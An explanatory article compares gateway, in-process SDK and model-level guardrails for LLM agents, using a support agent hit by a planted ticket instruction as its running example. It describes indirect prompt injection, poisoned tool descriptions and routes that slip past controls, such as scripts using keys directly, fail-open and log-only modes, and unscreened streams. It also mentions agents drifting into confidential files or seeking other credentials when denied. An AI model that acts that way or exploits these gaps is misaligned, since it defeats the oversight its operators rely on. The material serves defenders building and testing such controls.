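# Proxy-based, SDK-based and model-level guardrails for LLM agents: how they differ and how to test their coverage claims

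## What does it mean to govern an LLM agent, and where can a rule be enforced?

A large language model (LLM) produces text. An LLM agent is a program that turns some of that text into actions, such as querying databases, editing files, sending email and calling other services. The model chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Governing an agent means deciding which of those actions may take effect and preventing the rest.

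Products that do this take three broad approaches. A proxy, or gateway, is a separate service that the agent's network traffic must pass through. An in-process layer is governance code that developers install inside the agent program as a software development kit (SDK), middleware, a callback or a hook. A model-level guardrail relies on a model's judgement of what is safe. The choice matters because a control can evaluate only the actions that cross the point where it sits, as Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U explain in *guardscope* (2026), a framework for measuring such controls.

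### The agent loop

A customer-support agent, for example, might read tickets, query a customer database, send email and run scripts. When an employee asks it to deal with the morning's tickets, the program around the model, called the harness, sends the model that request along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns text that may contain a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with particular arguments, such as fetching the next ticket. The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back. With the ticket now in its input, the model returns a call to fetch the customer's record, and the harness runs that too. The model then drafts a reply and returns a call to email it.

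Anthropic's *agent loop* documentation describes a cycle that ends when the model produces output with no tool calls. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a coding agent might make hundreds of tool calls in response to one message, and the prompt lengthens as the conversation grows.

The ticket, the database record and the employer's instructions all reach the model as text in one prompt. Language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues pointed out in *AgentDojo* (2024), so a sentence in a ticket can work as a command. In a chatbot this would produce a bad answer, but an agent can act on the command, for example by sending an email that nobody can take back. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) therefore attach permission to each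 tool call, whereas older practice often gave the agent one broad credential at the start.

According to *SkVM* (2026), the harness manages the connection to the model, registers the tools, dispatches the calls and controls how much history fits into the model's input. Claude Code and OpenClaw are widely used harnesses. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) offers a stricter definition that requires four elements to be present while the task runs: the loop, a tool interface, management of the model's context, and control mechanisms such as limits and verification. On that definition, every harness already contains some governance, even if it is only a cap on the number of steps.

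### Tool servers and MCP

A harness can run a tool as a function in its own process or send the call to a tool server, a separate program that offers tools to agents. Harnesses commonly do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers added to public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. By July 2026, the project's main SDKs had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

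In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host is the application that contains the agent. It opens one client connection for each server, which may run on the same machine or remotely. The client requests a list of tools from the server, and the model chooses among them using each tool's name, plain-language description and argument schema. The client then sends the call, and the server executes it and returns a result. The full conversation stays with the host, so the server receives the call without most of the conversation that led to it.

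The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy, and its *Tools* page (2026) adds that a human should always be able to deny a call. The protocol leaves the enforcement mechanism to implementers. Microsoft objected to this in an April 2026 post introducing its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, saying that MCP has no built-in point for evaluating policy before a call runs. The July 2026 version of the protocol makes it easier for a gateway to do this. HTTP requests must now carry the tool's name in a header, so the gateway can authorise a call without parsing its body. The name is enough to enforce a rule such as "this agent may not send email", but a rule about who may receive the email also requires the call's arguments.

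### Deciding and enforcing

The word "guardrail" covers two components, a policy engine and an enforcement point. The policy engine decides from written rules whether an action may go ahead, and the enforcement point stops the action or lets it through. Security engineers have long separated the two, and Surapani and colleagues apply the distinction to agents, arguing that the model proposes an action but the system must still authorise it.

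Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a proposed open specification for checking agents' actions, gives the decision a compact form. An action is a tuple

$$a = (t, op, p, id, ctx, ts)$$

of the tool, the operation, its parameters, the identities behind the request, the context that has built up over the session, and a timestamp. A policy maps the action and the session context to one of five outcomes: allow, deny, modify, step up (ask a human) or defer (wait for more information). For the support agent, the tool might be email, the operation "send", and the parameters a recipient and a body, while the context records that the agent has just read customers' personal data. A rule can then deny email to outside addresses after such a read, even though the company permits the agent both to read records and to send email. Without the session context, the engine would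 have one ordinary email to judge.

The policy engine can run separately from the enforcement point. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway that gathers the facts and enforces the decisions, while the policy engine only computes a decision from the facts it receives. Engineers can therefore test the decisions in isolation and replay them later. Because of this separation, a product with an excellent policy language can still stop very little if few of the agent's actions reach its enforcement point.

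The engine in that gateway applies deterministic rules without consulting a model, so the same input always gives the same answer. A model could make the decision instead. It can consider things that are hard to write as rules, such as whether an email fits what the employee asked for, but its answer may vary, and the text it is judging can influence that answer. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) makes this last objection to rules that exist only in the agent's prompt. With such rules, the model that interprets untrusted data also has to enforce the limits, so an attack that corrupts its interpretation also compromises its enforcement.

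Prompt-only rules are nevertheless common in practice. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared 14 policy layers in production systems and found that five relied on the agent's own model to follow written instructions, while none of the academic proposals in the comparison did. Microsoft tested the prompt-only approach internally with 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, and reported a policy violation rate of 26.67%. The figure comes from a post that presents Microsoft's own rule-based alternative, and it would surely change with another model or set of prompts. The test is therefore better evidence that some violations get through than of how often they do.

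Deterministic does not mean correct, of course. A rule whose author forgot a case will miss that case every time.

### The three approaches on one path

Following the support agent from request to effect shows where each control can sit.

| Stage in the loop | Control that can sit there |
|---|---|
| The request, instructions and tool results go to the model | Model gateway (a proxy for calls to the model), or an in-process hook before the model call |
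| The model produces its next output | The agent model's own training |
| The harness prepares to run a tool call | In-process layer |
| The call travels to a tool server | Tool gateway (a proxy for calls to tool servers) |
| The action takes effect on a machine | Operating-system kernel |

"Model-level" has two meanings, and only one of them has a row in the table. It can mean the trained behaviour of the agent's own model, including its tendency to refuse harmful requests and follow the rules in its prompt. This protection has no separate enforcement point because it consists of the model not issuing harmful calls. The term can also mean a guard model, a separate model that classifies inputs, outputs or proposed actions as safe or unsafe. A guard model has no fixed place on the path, and a proxy or an in-process layer has to act on its verdict. The three approaches are therefore not mutually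 exclusive. "Proxy" and "in-process" describe where a rule is enforced, while "model-level" describes what kind of judge is used, so one product may well combine the two.

In Errico's comparison, code inside the agent program has access to the user's original request and the whole conversation, but buggy or malicious code can bypass it when calling a tool. A gateway has less context but is harder to bypass if the network forces all tool traffic through it. Rules can also be enforced at two points outside the three approaches. Kernel enforcement covers almost everything the agent's processes do, but it does not have access to the content of what they send. For a hosted agent, hooks supplied by the vendor may be the only place where a customer can attach a policy.

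### What can go wrong

Security lists such as the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications group threats into attack classes. Six classes recur throughout the literature on these tools.

In direct prompt injection, the person talking to the agent writes input meant to override its standing instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions for the agent to follow in content it reads, such as a web page, an email or a ticket. With a poisoned tool description, the operator of a malicious tool server exploits the same weakness by hiding instructions in the text that tells the model what a tool is for. Excessive privilege means that the agent holds broader credentials than its task needs, such as a calendar tool with administrator rights over a company's office suite. It is a condition rather than an attack, and it makes every attack or mistake more damaging. Data leakage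 through permitted actions occurs when policy allows each step but the steps together send data out. Poisoned memory is false information that an attacker gets into an agent's long-term store, where it influences later sessions.

Some harmful actions involve no attacker. Errico calls one form "intent drift" and gives the example of a user asking an agent to help prepare for a client meeting. The agent looks up the account, searches the client's emails, notices a mention of a competitor's prices, looks into it, and ends up in confidential strategy documents. Each step has a plausible reason. An agent that is denied permission may likewise look for other credentials when it should report the problem. These cases contain no malicious text for a detector to find, but a rule about which documents the agent may open works regardless of why the agent tries to open them.

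### How testers measure protection

The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. An agent that does nothing would score well on this measure, so testers also report task utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. The two scores can still mislead if a test counts blocked actions and completed tasks separately. In the systematic review *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) prefer the safe success rate, which credits a task only if the agent completed it correctly without breaking any safety rule. They report one study of agents that handle transactions, in which a control blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. Although this is a single study, it is a good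 reason to ask what happened to the task after an action was blocked.

Tests also differ in how hard the attacker tries. A static test runs a fixed set of attacks, while an adaptive test uses attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. The difference is large in principle, because it is easy to build a defence that stops a particular list of attacks and little else.

AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues, is the benchmark most often cited in work on agent defences. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has working tools, 74 in all, and data that the agent can read and change. There are 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 injection tasks, such as sending money to the attacker. Within each setting, the benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task, which gives 629 security cases (40 × 6 for the workspace,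 21 × 5 for Slack, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for banking). The attack text sits in places that an outsider could plausibly control, such as an incoming email.

After each run, fixed code checks the state of the simulated world, such as whether money moved or an email was sent. The designers avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. They report three numbers. Benign utility is the share of user tasks solved with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task with no adversarial side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

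Debenedetti and colleagues intended AgentDojo as a framework to which others would add adaptive attacks. Their own first attempt at one was mild, since it only picked the most effective of four prewritten messages for each task. A low attack success rate "on AgentDojo" may therefore come from a static test or a demanding adaptive one, and readers can't tell which from the benchmark's name alone. The benchmark remains in use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through all four suites, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations of user and injection tasks in the benchmark.

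The 2024 scores are for models that nobody would now choose, but one result is still useful because it depends on how the tasks are structured. A simple defence made the model commit to a set of tools before it read any untrusted data. Attack success fell to 7.5%, largely because many user tasks needed only read access, while the attacker needed write access. In 17% of cases, however, the tools required for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack, so the defence could not prevent it.

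### One ticket with a planted instruction

The support agent belongs with that 17%. Suppose one of the morning's tickets contains a planted instruction to email customer data to an outside address. This is indirect prompt injection, and the outcome is data leakage through permitted actions. How many customers it affects depends on how much of the database the agent can access. Removing the agent's access to the database or the email tool would stop the attack, but the agent could then no longer do its job.

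Each approach could intervene. A guard model might flag the ticket's text before the agent's model receives it. The agent's model might treat the instruction as part of a customer's message and continue its task. If it requests the email anyway, an in-process layer can compare the request with what the employee originally wanted, and a tool gateway can reject the recipient if email goes through it. But the agent also runs scripts, and Toyoda and colleagues note that agent code can open network connections directly, so customer data could leave the company without any email call for a rule to match.

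## How does a proxy govern an agent, and what can it see?

A proxy runs outside the agent program, so a security team can change the proxy's rules without changing the agent, and one proxy can serve many agents. The checks a proxy can make depend on whether it is a model gateway, which carries calls to the language model, or a tool gateway, which carries calls to tool servers. Some products, including the open-source projects LiteLLM and agentgateway, do both.

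### Model gateways

Each time the harness calls the model for the next step, a model gateway receives the whole prompt, including the employee's request and the text of the ticket. The model's reply, including any tool call, also passes through the gateway.

LiteLLM's *Guardrails* documentation describes four modes for a check. A `pre_call` check runs before the model receives the prompt. A `during_call` check examines the prompt while the model is working, and LiteLLM holds back the reply until the check finishes. This reduces the delay, but the model provider already has the text by then, so LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* page lists `during_call` as able to block but not to mask sensitive data, which `pre_call` can do. A `post_call` check examines the reply before the harness receives it. A `logging_only` check records a verdict after the call has finished and never blocks.

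A `pre_call` check is the natural defence against the instruction planted in the support agent's ticket, since the ticket is part of the prompt. If that check misses the instruction, a `post_call` check can still block the model's proposed tool call. LiteLLM offers a guardrail that applies allow and deny rules to the tool calls in a model's replies. Blocking the proposed call works even when the tool runs inside the harness, where no tool gateway could intercept it.

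But the gateway takes no part in executing the calls it releases. If the model proposes to run a script, the gateway can check the proposal but cannot observe which files the script opens or where it connects. The outcome reaches the gateway only if the harness includes it in the next prompt.

How much a check reads also depends on its settings and the format of the traffic. An administrator can set LiteLLM to leave tool results out of a scan, although indirect prompt injection often arrives in them. A similar setting leaves out the system prompt, which is useful because some desktop applications send a long one with every request, and a strict injection filter can block it even when the user's own text is harmless. LiteLLM acknowledges that when it uses the screening service Lakera, the check on replies reads ordinary chat completions but not replies in OpenAI's Responses format or Anthropic's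 Messages format. A guardrail also runs only when the agent program names it in a request, unless an administrator switches it on by default or attaches it to a key, team or model.

### One call through a tool gateway

Suppose the support agent reads a ticket and its model returns a call to look up the customer's record. The harness sends the call to a tool gateway. LiteLLM, agentgateway and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents on Amazon Web Services (AWS), all put similar checks between the call and the database, though the order varies. AgentCore's policy feature became generally available on March 3, 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

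The gateway first establishes who is calling. In the sequence described in agentgateway's *About MCP guardrails*, it validates the caller's token and makes the token's claims, such as the user's role, available to later rules. The language model writes the arguments of the call but cannot invent or alter the claims in the token. This distinction is central to the design described in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*.

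An agent requests a list of tools before it calls any of them, and the gateway can shorten that list. AgentCore omits every tool that policy would deny in all circumstances, so the model never reads those tools' descriptions. Because the list is built before any call has arguments, policy can still deny a particular call to a listed tool, as AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* explains.

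Poisoned tool descriptions also arrive in the list. LiteLLM's *MCP Guardrails* page describes a scan of each tool's description and the descriptions in its argument schema. If the scan flags a tool, LiteLLM hides it and refuses calls to it, even from a client that already knows its name. LiteLLM says this "stops tool poisoning", but it stops only the poisoned descriptions that the scanner recognises.

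The lookup call carries two arguments, a customer number and the maximum number of records to return, but some rules can't read them. In agentgateway, an authorization rule can use the tool's name, its server and the caller's claims, but agentgateway's *MCP authorization* warns that arguments are unavailable at that point. An administrator who writes only an authorization rule therefore limits who may use the lookup tool, but not how many customers they may look up. Agentgateway's guardrail processor, a separate component, can read the arguments and reject or rewrite the call. Gateways can also pass the arguments to an outside policy engine. In an example from Kube Agentic Networking, a Kubernetes project, a rule in the Rego language permits a tool call only for two named code repositories.

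AgentCore evaluates identity and arguments together, using Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed. A rule for the lookup might be:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"CustomerDB___find_records",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway identifier>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "support" &&
  context.input.max_records == 1
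};
```

The first part names the kind of caller, the tool and the gateway. The condition requires the caller's token to include a support role and the model's arguments to set a limit of one record. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides any number of `permit` rules, according to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*. If a planted instruction led the model to request the whole customer table, the gateway would refuse, but it would allow the model to request the same data one customer at a time.

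AWS's page also shows how a deterministic rule can differ from what its author meant. The stated requirement is refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule beside it tests for amounts under 500, so the agent could not refund exactly $500.

If the rule permits the lookup, the gateway adds the credential that the database requires, so the harness never needs to hold it. In AWS's *Setting up Outbound Auth*, an administrator registers an API key with AgentCore, which places it in a header or query parameter of the outgoing request. For tool servers that use MCP, AWS also supports OAuth tokens and the gateway's own service role. The gateway then forwards the call, and the tool server runs the query.

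The result comes back through the gateway, which can screen it before the model receives it. This matters even for a company's own database, because a customer record may contain notes that an outsider wrote. LiteLLM can mask personal data in the result or block the result. In June 2026, AgentCore gained a similar ability through AWS's content-screening service, which checks inputs and outputs for prompt injection and sensitive data, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). Such screening often relies on guard models, so its decisions are less certain than those of the Cedar rule.

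Finally, the gateway writes a log record. AgentCore logs every policy evaluation, and agentgateway can add the call's arguments and result to its access log. The log is good evidence of what the gateway decided, but it has no entry for actions that didn't go through the gateway.

If the policy had denied the lookup, AgentCore would have returned a tool result marked as an error, with a short explanation. LiteLLM does much the same by default when it runs tools for the model. The agent can then continue with the rest of its work, but the model can also propose another way to get the data. LiteLLM can be set to fail the whole request instead, which is safer but will presumably interrupt more legitimate work.

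### What a gateway cannot take into account

The two positions give a gateway different evidence about the same action.

| Information | Model gateway | Tool gateway |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request and the conversation | In the prompt | Not by default |
| The model's written reply | Yes | No |
| Arguments of a tool call | As the model proposes them | As the harness sends them, if the call goes through the gateway |
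| Result of a tool call | Once the harness includes it in a prompt | When the tool server returns it |
| Connections that the agent's scripts open elsewhere | No | No |

A tool gateway is seriously limited by not seeing the conversation. In AgentCore, an ordinary Cedar rule can check the call's input parameters and the caller's identity, and AWS's *Schema constraints* rules out other context fields unless the rule uses content screening. An ordinary rule therefore cannot catch data leakage through permitted actions when only the sequence of calls reveals the leak.

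The support agent's email tool presents the same difficulty. A rule cannot block all outside addresses, because customers have them. The right recipient depends on which ticket the agent is answering, and a rule that checks each email call on its own has no access to the ticket.

A gateway can recover some of this context by keeping a record of earlier calls. AWS's *Temporal policies* page describes rules that depend on earlier events in a session, such as one that permits a share sale only if a matching approval came within the previous hour. A rule could similarly permit an email only to the sender of a ticket that the agent had recently fetched. This would stop the planted instruction from sending customer data to a third party, but not from sending it in a reply to an attacker who had opened the ticket.

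A rule can use only the current session's history, going back at most 24 hours. The caller supplies the session identifier, and each new session starts with an empty history. A limit of 20 customer lookups per session therefore does not cap the total for a caller who can keep opening sessions, as AWS cautions.

Putting gateways on both the model and tool connections covers more of the agent loop. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit defines eight points in that loop where a policy can intervene, and *MCP Guardrails with AARM and Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* (Posta, 2026) maps agentgateway onto them. The gateway covers the four points before and after each model call and each tool call. Code inside the agent has to cover the other four, which are the start and end of the session, the arrival of the user's request and the final answer.

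Some MCP traffic crosses a tool gateway without any policy decision. Besides tools, an MCP server can offer prompts (ready-made instructions) and resources (readable data). AgentCore applies policy only to tools and always lets requests for prompts and resources through, while agentgateway's rules can filter all three. This difference matters to customers worried about indirect prompt injection, because someone could plant an instruction in a resource.

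### Making the route compulsory

None of these checks forces an agent to use the gateway. AWS calls AgentCore's gateway "a single checkpoint the LLM can't circumvent", but according to the same article, its enforcement covers only tool traffic that goes through it. Whether an agent can send traffic around the gateway depends on the customer's network and where the keys are kept.

*Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI* (Ableidinger, 2026) notes that an agent on a laptop typically inherits access to everything its user can reach, often including the full network and the credentials in memory. If the support agent's environment contains the database key, a script can use that key to connect to the database directly, so the Cedar rule never runs.

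One remedy is to keep the real keys only in the gateway and give the agent a credential that only the gateway accepts. LiteLLM does this for model calls, where its configuration refers to the model provider's key and clients authenticate with a key that LiteLLM has issued. If a tool gateway did the same, a script could still reach the database directly but could not log in.

Besides keeping the keys from the agent, the company has to block outbound connections from the agent's environment to anything except its gateways, because sending stolen data to an attacker's server requires no company credential. Withholding the keys is still necessary with this block in place. An agent that holds a real key can reveal it in an email that policy permits, and an attacker can then use it from another network. With both measures in place, the agent can act on the company's services over the network only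 through the gateways.

Toyoda and colleagues treat a gateway with this kind of forced routing as a different design from the same gateway without it. They also distinguish between checking an action and preventing it. The gateway checks calls that cross it, while the network block prevents direct connections whether or not they are harmless. A company that adopts forced routing has to find out what its agents legitimately connect to, such as software download sites, and provide a route for each.

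A harness can start a tool server on the agent's own machine as a child process and exchange messages with it without using the network, so blocking outbound traffic doesn't stop those calls. One solution is to have the gateway start the server, as agentgateway's configuration allows, so that the calls pass through the gateway's rules. File edits that the harness makes directly still bypass those rules.

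### How much delay a gateway adds

Most published latency figures come from companies or projects with a gateway to promote. They usually report the 99th percentile, the delay that 99% of requests stay below.

The agentgateway project compared its own software with LiteLLM in June 2026. Sun (2026) used a mock model server that immediately returned a fixed answer, so the result would reflect the gateway and not the model. In the second test, the target for both gateways was 3,000 requests a second. According to agentgateway (2026), its 99th-percentile latency was under 0.5 milliseconds, compared with over 30 milliseconds for LiteLLM, which averaged only 2,466 requests a second. Agentgateway used about 13 megabytes of memory, and LiteLLM used nearly 12 gigabytes.

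LiteLLM has since published figures for a new gateway written in Rust. It reports that the gateway adds about 0.7 milliseconds of delay at the 99th percentile, compared with 257.7 milliseconds for its first version, written in Python. The Python figure is much worse than the one its competitor reported for LiteLLM. The two tests may have used different versions as well as different loads, and neither figure reliably predicts the delay under another company's traffic.

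In July 2026, Broadcom, which is outside the gateway projects, measured roughly 2 milliseconds of overhead for Envoy AI Gateway, another open-source gateway, under sustained business use. This was about 0.01% of the total response time, which implies that requests took around 20 seconds each. This account of the test comes from Tetrate, which sells gateway products.

Security settings can add more delay than forwarding does. Envoy AI Gateway encrypts the session identifiers it gives to tool clients, which adds tens of milliseconds to each new session with default settings. According to the project, weaker key derivation reduces this to 1 or 2 milliseconds. A guard model adds further delay because the gateway must wait for its answer. A benchmark with a mock model and no screening is therefore a poor guide to the delay in a deployment that screens every prompt and tool result.

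### Streaming and failures

Language models usually stream their replies, sending text in pieces as they produce it. A gateway that checks complete replies must either hold the pieces until the check is done, which makes the user wait, or forward them immediately and risk releasing text that the check later rejects. LiteLLM applies its guardrails to both streamed and ordinary replies by default, but an administrator can restrict a guardrail to one kind, and the other kind then bypasses it. Testing only ordinary replies would not reveal that streamed replies bypass a guardrail.

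Many gateways also cap how much of a request they hold for inspection, because reading a request of unlimited size would use up memory and delay streaming (Guan, 2026, *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway*). Guan also describes flaws in agentgateway, since fixed, in which the policy evaluated something different from what the gateway forwarded. In the current version, a rule that requires the complete request fails to evaluate if the request is too long. However, a deny rule that fails to evaluate does not deny anything, so the documentation recommends writing such rules as positive requirements, which do block the request when evaluation fails.

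A gateway that relies on a separate policy server must also fail either closed or open when that server fails. By default, agentgateway rejects the call if the server is unreachable or returns an invalid answer, but an administrator can choose to let the call through. In LiteLLM, the behaviour depends on the guard service. According to LiteLLM's *EnkryptAI Guardrails* page, a failure of the EnkryptAI service raises an exception, but LiteLLM advertises a fail-open option for several other services, including Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS.

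A control can also be missing from the start. If a custom guardrail for tool results does not support its configured mode, LiteLLM logs an error, skips the guardrail and continues starting up, so its documentation tells administrators to check the startup logs. When a model request leads LiteLLM to call a tool, the tool call does not inherit the guardrails that the request selected, so an administrator has to switch them on by default. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* describes a mode in which AgentCore's policy engine records the actions it would have denied but does not block them. Administrators can use this mode to try out a rule, but if nobody changes the setting afterwards, the agent will still carry out every action logged as a denial.

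### The gateway as a store of secrets

Moving keys from many agent programs into one gateway makes it easier to control who can use them, but it also makes the gateway a more valuable target. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials from the systems they ran on.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) identifies the compromised releases as 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which appeared on PyPI, the main public Python package repository, on March 24. The malicious code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens, SSH keys and environment variables, and sent what it found to a domain LiteLLM did not control. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed or run either version to replace every credential on the affected systems. OSV (2026), a public vulnerability database, also records the compromise. FutureSearch, the research company that first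 reported it to PyPI, published its own account in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

LiteLLM's sample configuration reads the keys for model providers and guard services from environment variables, so a gateway set up this way would have exposed all of those keys if it ran a compromised version of LiteLLM.

Sources disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert for British health organisations, gives the quarantine time as 13:38, almost three hours after the upload. LiteLLM's advice covers installations up to 16:00, and that longer period is the safer one for a company checking its exposure.

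Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran while building its software. LiteLLM had not fixed the scanner to a known version, and its build steps shared an environment that held long-lived publishing credentials. As the two executives understand it, attackers got those credentials through a compromised copy of the scanner and used them to publish the packages.

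The attack succeeded without anyone defeating the gateway's rules. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because it used fixed versions of its dependencies, but agent frameworks and tool servers that installed LiteLLM as a library could receive the malicious code without running a gateway. Careless dependency management is therefore a risk in any agent software, though a central gateway increases the damage because it holds many keys. Fixed dependency versions reduce the chance of running a malicious package, and short-lived keys with narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with stolen keys.

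## How does an SDK govern an agent from inside its own program?

When the support agent's model returns a call to send an email, the harness holds that call in memory before running it. An in-process layer checks the call before anything leaves the program. It can also check the local file edits that a gateway would miss.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, released in April 2026, is a large example. Its central component is a policy engine, and it has packages for Python, TypeScript, Rust, Go and .NET.

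### Four ways to intercept a call

The simplest technique is to wrap the tool. The developer gives the harness a new function with the same name as the original, and the new function checks the policy before it runs the original. According to Microsoft's *Releases*, version 3.3 of the toolkit added a function for this, `govern()`, which takes two lines of code. Wrapping requires no support from the agent's framework, but it protects only the tools the developer remembered to wrap.

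The other three techniques depend on the framework. A callback is a function the framework runs when an event occurs, such as the start of a tool call. If the framework ignores the callback's return value, the callback can record a harmful call but not stop it. Middleware is a chain of functions around an operation. Each function receives the request and can block it by not passing it on. A pre-tool hook handles only tool calls. The harness runs it before each one and follows the decision it returns.

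Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit uses whatever extension points a framework offers, including callbacks in LangChain and middleware in Microsoft Agent Framework, according to *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*. Siddique (2026), in *Governance at the Speed of Agents*, demonstrates the middleware approach with a loan agent. The agent has three tools, which check a credit score, look up rates and approve a small loan, but the middleware's list of allowed tools contains only the first two. The model can still request the approval tool, but the middleware refuses the call.

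### Where the check sits

The four techniques put the same few lines in different places. In simplified form, a harness with a check before each tool call looks like this:

```
function run_tool_call(call, session):
    snapshot = {
        tool:          call.name,
        arguments:     call.arguments,
        user_request:  session.user_request,
        earlier_calls: session.earlier_calls
    }

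    try:
        verdict = policy.evaluate(snapshot)
    on error:
        verdict = DENY

    log(call, verdict)

    if verdict is MODIFY:
        call.arguments = verdict.new_arguments
    else if verdict is ASK_HUMAN:
        if not human_approves(call):      # no answer counts as a refusal
            return error_result("not approved")
    else if verdict is not ALLOW:
        return error_result(verdict.reason)

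    return tools[call.name](call.arguments)
```

Only the last line affects the outside world. When a call is denied, that line doesn't run and the model gets an error instead, much as it does when a gateway denies a call.

If the verdict is to modify, the harness runs the tool with new arguments, for example an email body without the customer's card number. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, which defines the toolkit's next policy layer, calls this verdict "transform". It calls the request for a human decision "escalate" and requires the harness to deny the action if nobody has set up a way to request one. A fifth verdict, "warn", lets the action proceed and records a warning. The Strands Agents framework documents an integration with another option, "steer", which gives the model feedback about the call it proposed.

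A policy can require more than one person's approval. In a sample from Microsoft's *agentmesh 4.0.0*, for example, any deployment needs two approvals. The toolkit's older default check instead denies the call whenever a policy requires human approval, according to Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification from May. If a developer turns on the approval requirement without connecting an approval process, the agent therefore can't use any tools.

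The harness still has to carry out the verdict. A harness with a bug in its handling of "transform" could request a redacted version of an email and then send the original.

### How the toolkit reaches a decision

A policy in the toolkit is a text file of rules. Each rule compares one field of the proposed action with a value. A policy for the support agent could be:

```
name: support-agent
rules:
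  - name: allow-ticket-tools
    condition:
      field: tool_name
      operator: in
      value: [get_ticket, find_customer, send_email]
    action: allow
    priority: 10
defaults:
  action: deny
```

This policy permits three tools and denies everything else, including the tool that runs scripts. Without the last two lines, it would allow any action that no rule matches.

The engine sorts the rules by priority and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, it checks any external policy engines the developer has connected, which can use the Rego or Cedar languages, and then falls back on the default. A high-priority rule that allows an action therefore overrides a lower-priority rule that denies it, whereas in Cedar a matching `forbid` always wins. Because the engine checks external policies only when none of its own rules match, one broad "allow" in the text file can keep a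 Cedar policy from ever running. To resolve conflicts between policies, an administrator can choose a different strategy in which any denial prevails.

Companies can also place policies in a hierarchy of folders, so that a rule near the top applies to many projects. Microsoft calls higher-level denials immutable, and the engine discards any lower-level rule that tries to replace a denial by reusing its name. But under the draft, the engine also keeps rules with new names and sorts the whole list by priority, so a project could still add a higher-priority exception. Microsoft's *agt-policies*, an alpha release of the next policy layer, closes this gap by preventing a lower-level permission from cancelling a higher-level denial that covers the same action.

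Besides the rule files, the toolkit has a simpler policy object with a list of allowed tools, a list of forbidden text patterns and a limit on the number of calls, which is ten per request unless the developer changes it. If each ticket takes three calls (fetch it, look up the customer, send the reply), the support agent would finish three tickets and stop after fetching the fourth. By default, the engine checks for forbidden patterns by converting the call's arguments to text and searching for the string, ignoring case, so a ban on "password" would also block a harmless email about resetting one.

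Changing the rules is harder with an SDK than with a proxy. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, notes that changing a policy means editing a file, running tests and deploying, so compliance and legal staff depend on engineers.

### Identity and the audit log

The toolkit gives each agent a cryptographic identity, which Microsoft's *Glossary* defines as an Ed25519 key pair. The agent signs its messages with the private key, and other agents use the public key to confirm who sent them. Each agent also has a trust score from 0 to 1,000 that rises or falls with its behaviour. An agent that delegates work to another can pass on only a narrower set of permissions than its own.

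Signatures prevent one agent from impersonating another, but an attacker can still hijack an agent with a planted instruction, without obtaining its key, and the agent would continue to sign its messages correctly. A company with a single support agent gains little from signatures, and Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* acknowledges that the full set of components may be overkill for simple uses.

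The audit log links its entries by cryptographic hashes, so altering an old entry breaks the chain after it. This makes tampering detectable if someone outside the program holds a trustworthy copy of a later hash. Otherwise, an intruder who controls the whole log could rebuild the chain. Version 3.6 can write entries to the container's standard output, where a separate system can collect them.

The log records what the agent attempted and whether policy allowed it, but not the outcome. If the support agent's email bounces, the log still shows an allowed action. In the next policy layer, telemetry also omits prompts and tool arguments by default. This protects customers' data, but an investigator using the telemetry could tell that the agent sent an email without being able to tell who it was addressed to.

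### What the latency figure measures

Microsoft advertises a delay of under 0.1 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, which it says covers only policy evaluation, the time the engine takes to apply its rules. Microsoft describes this as the full overhead for one agent in one process, but it can't include the time a person takes to approve a call or a guard model takes to classify one.

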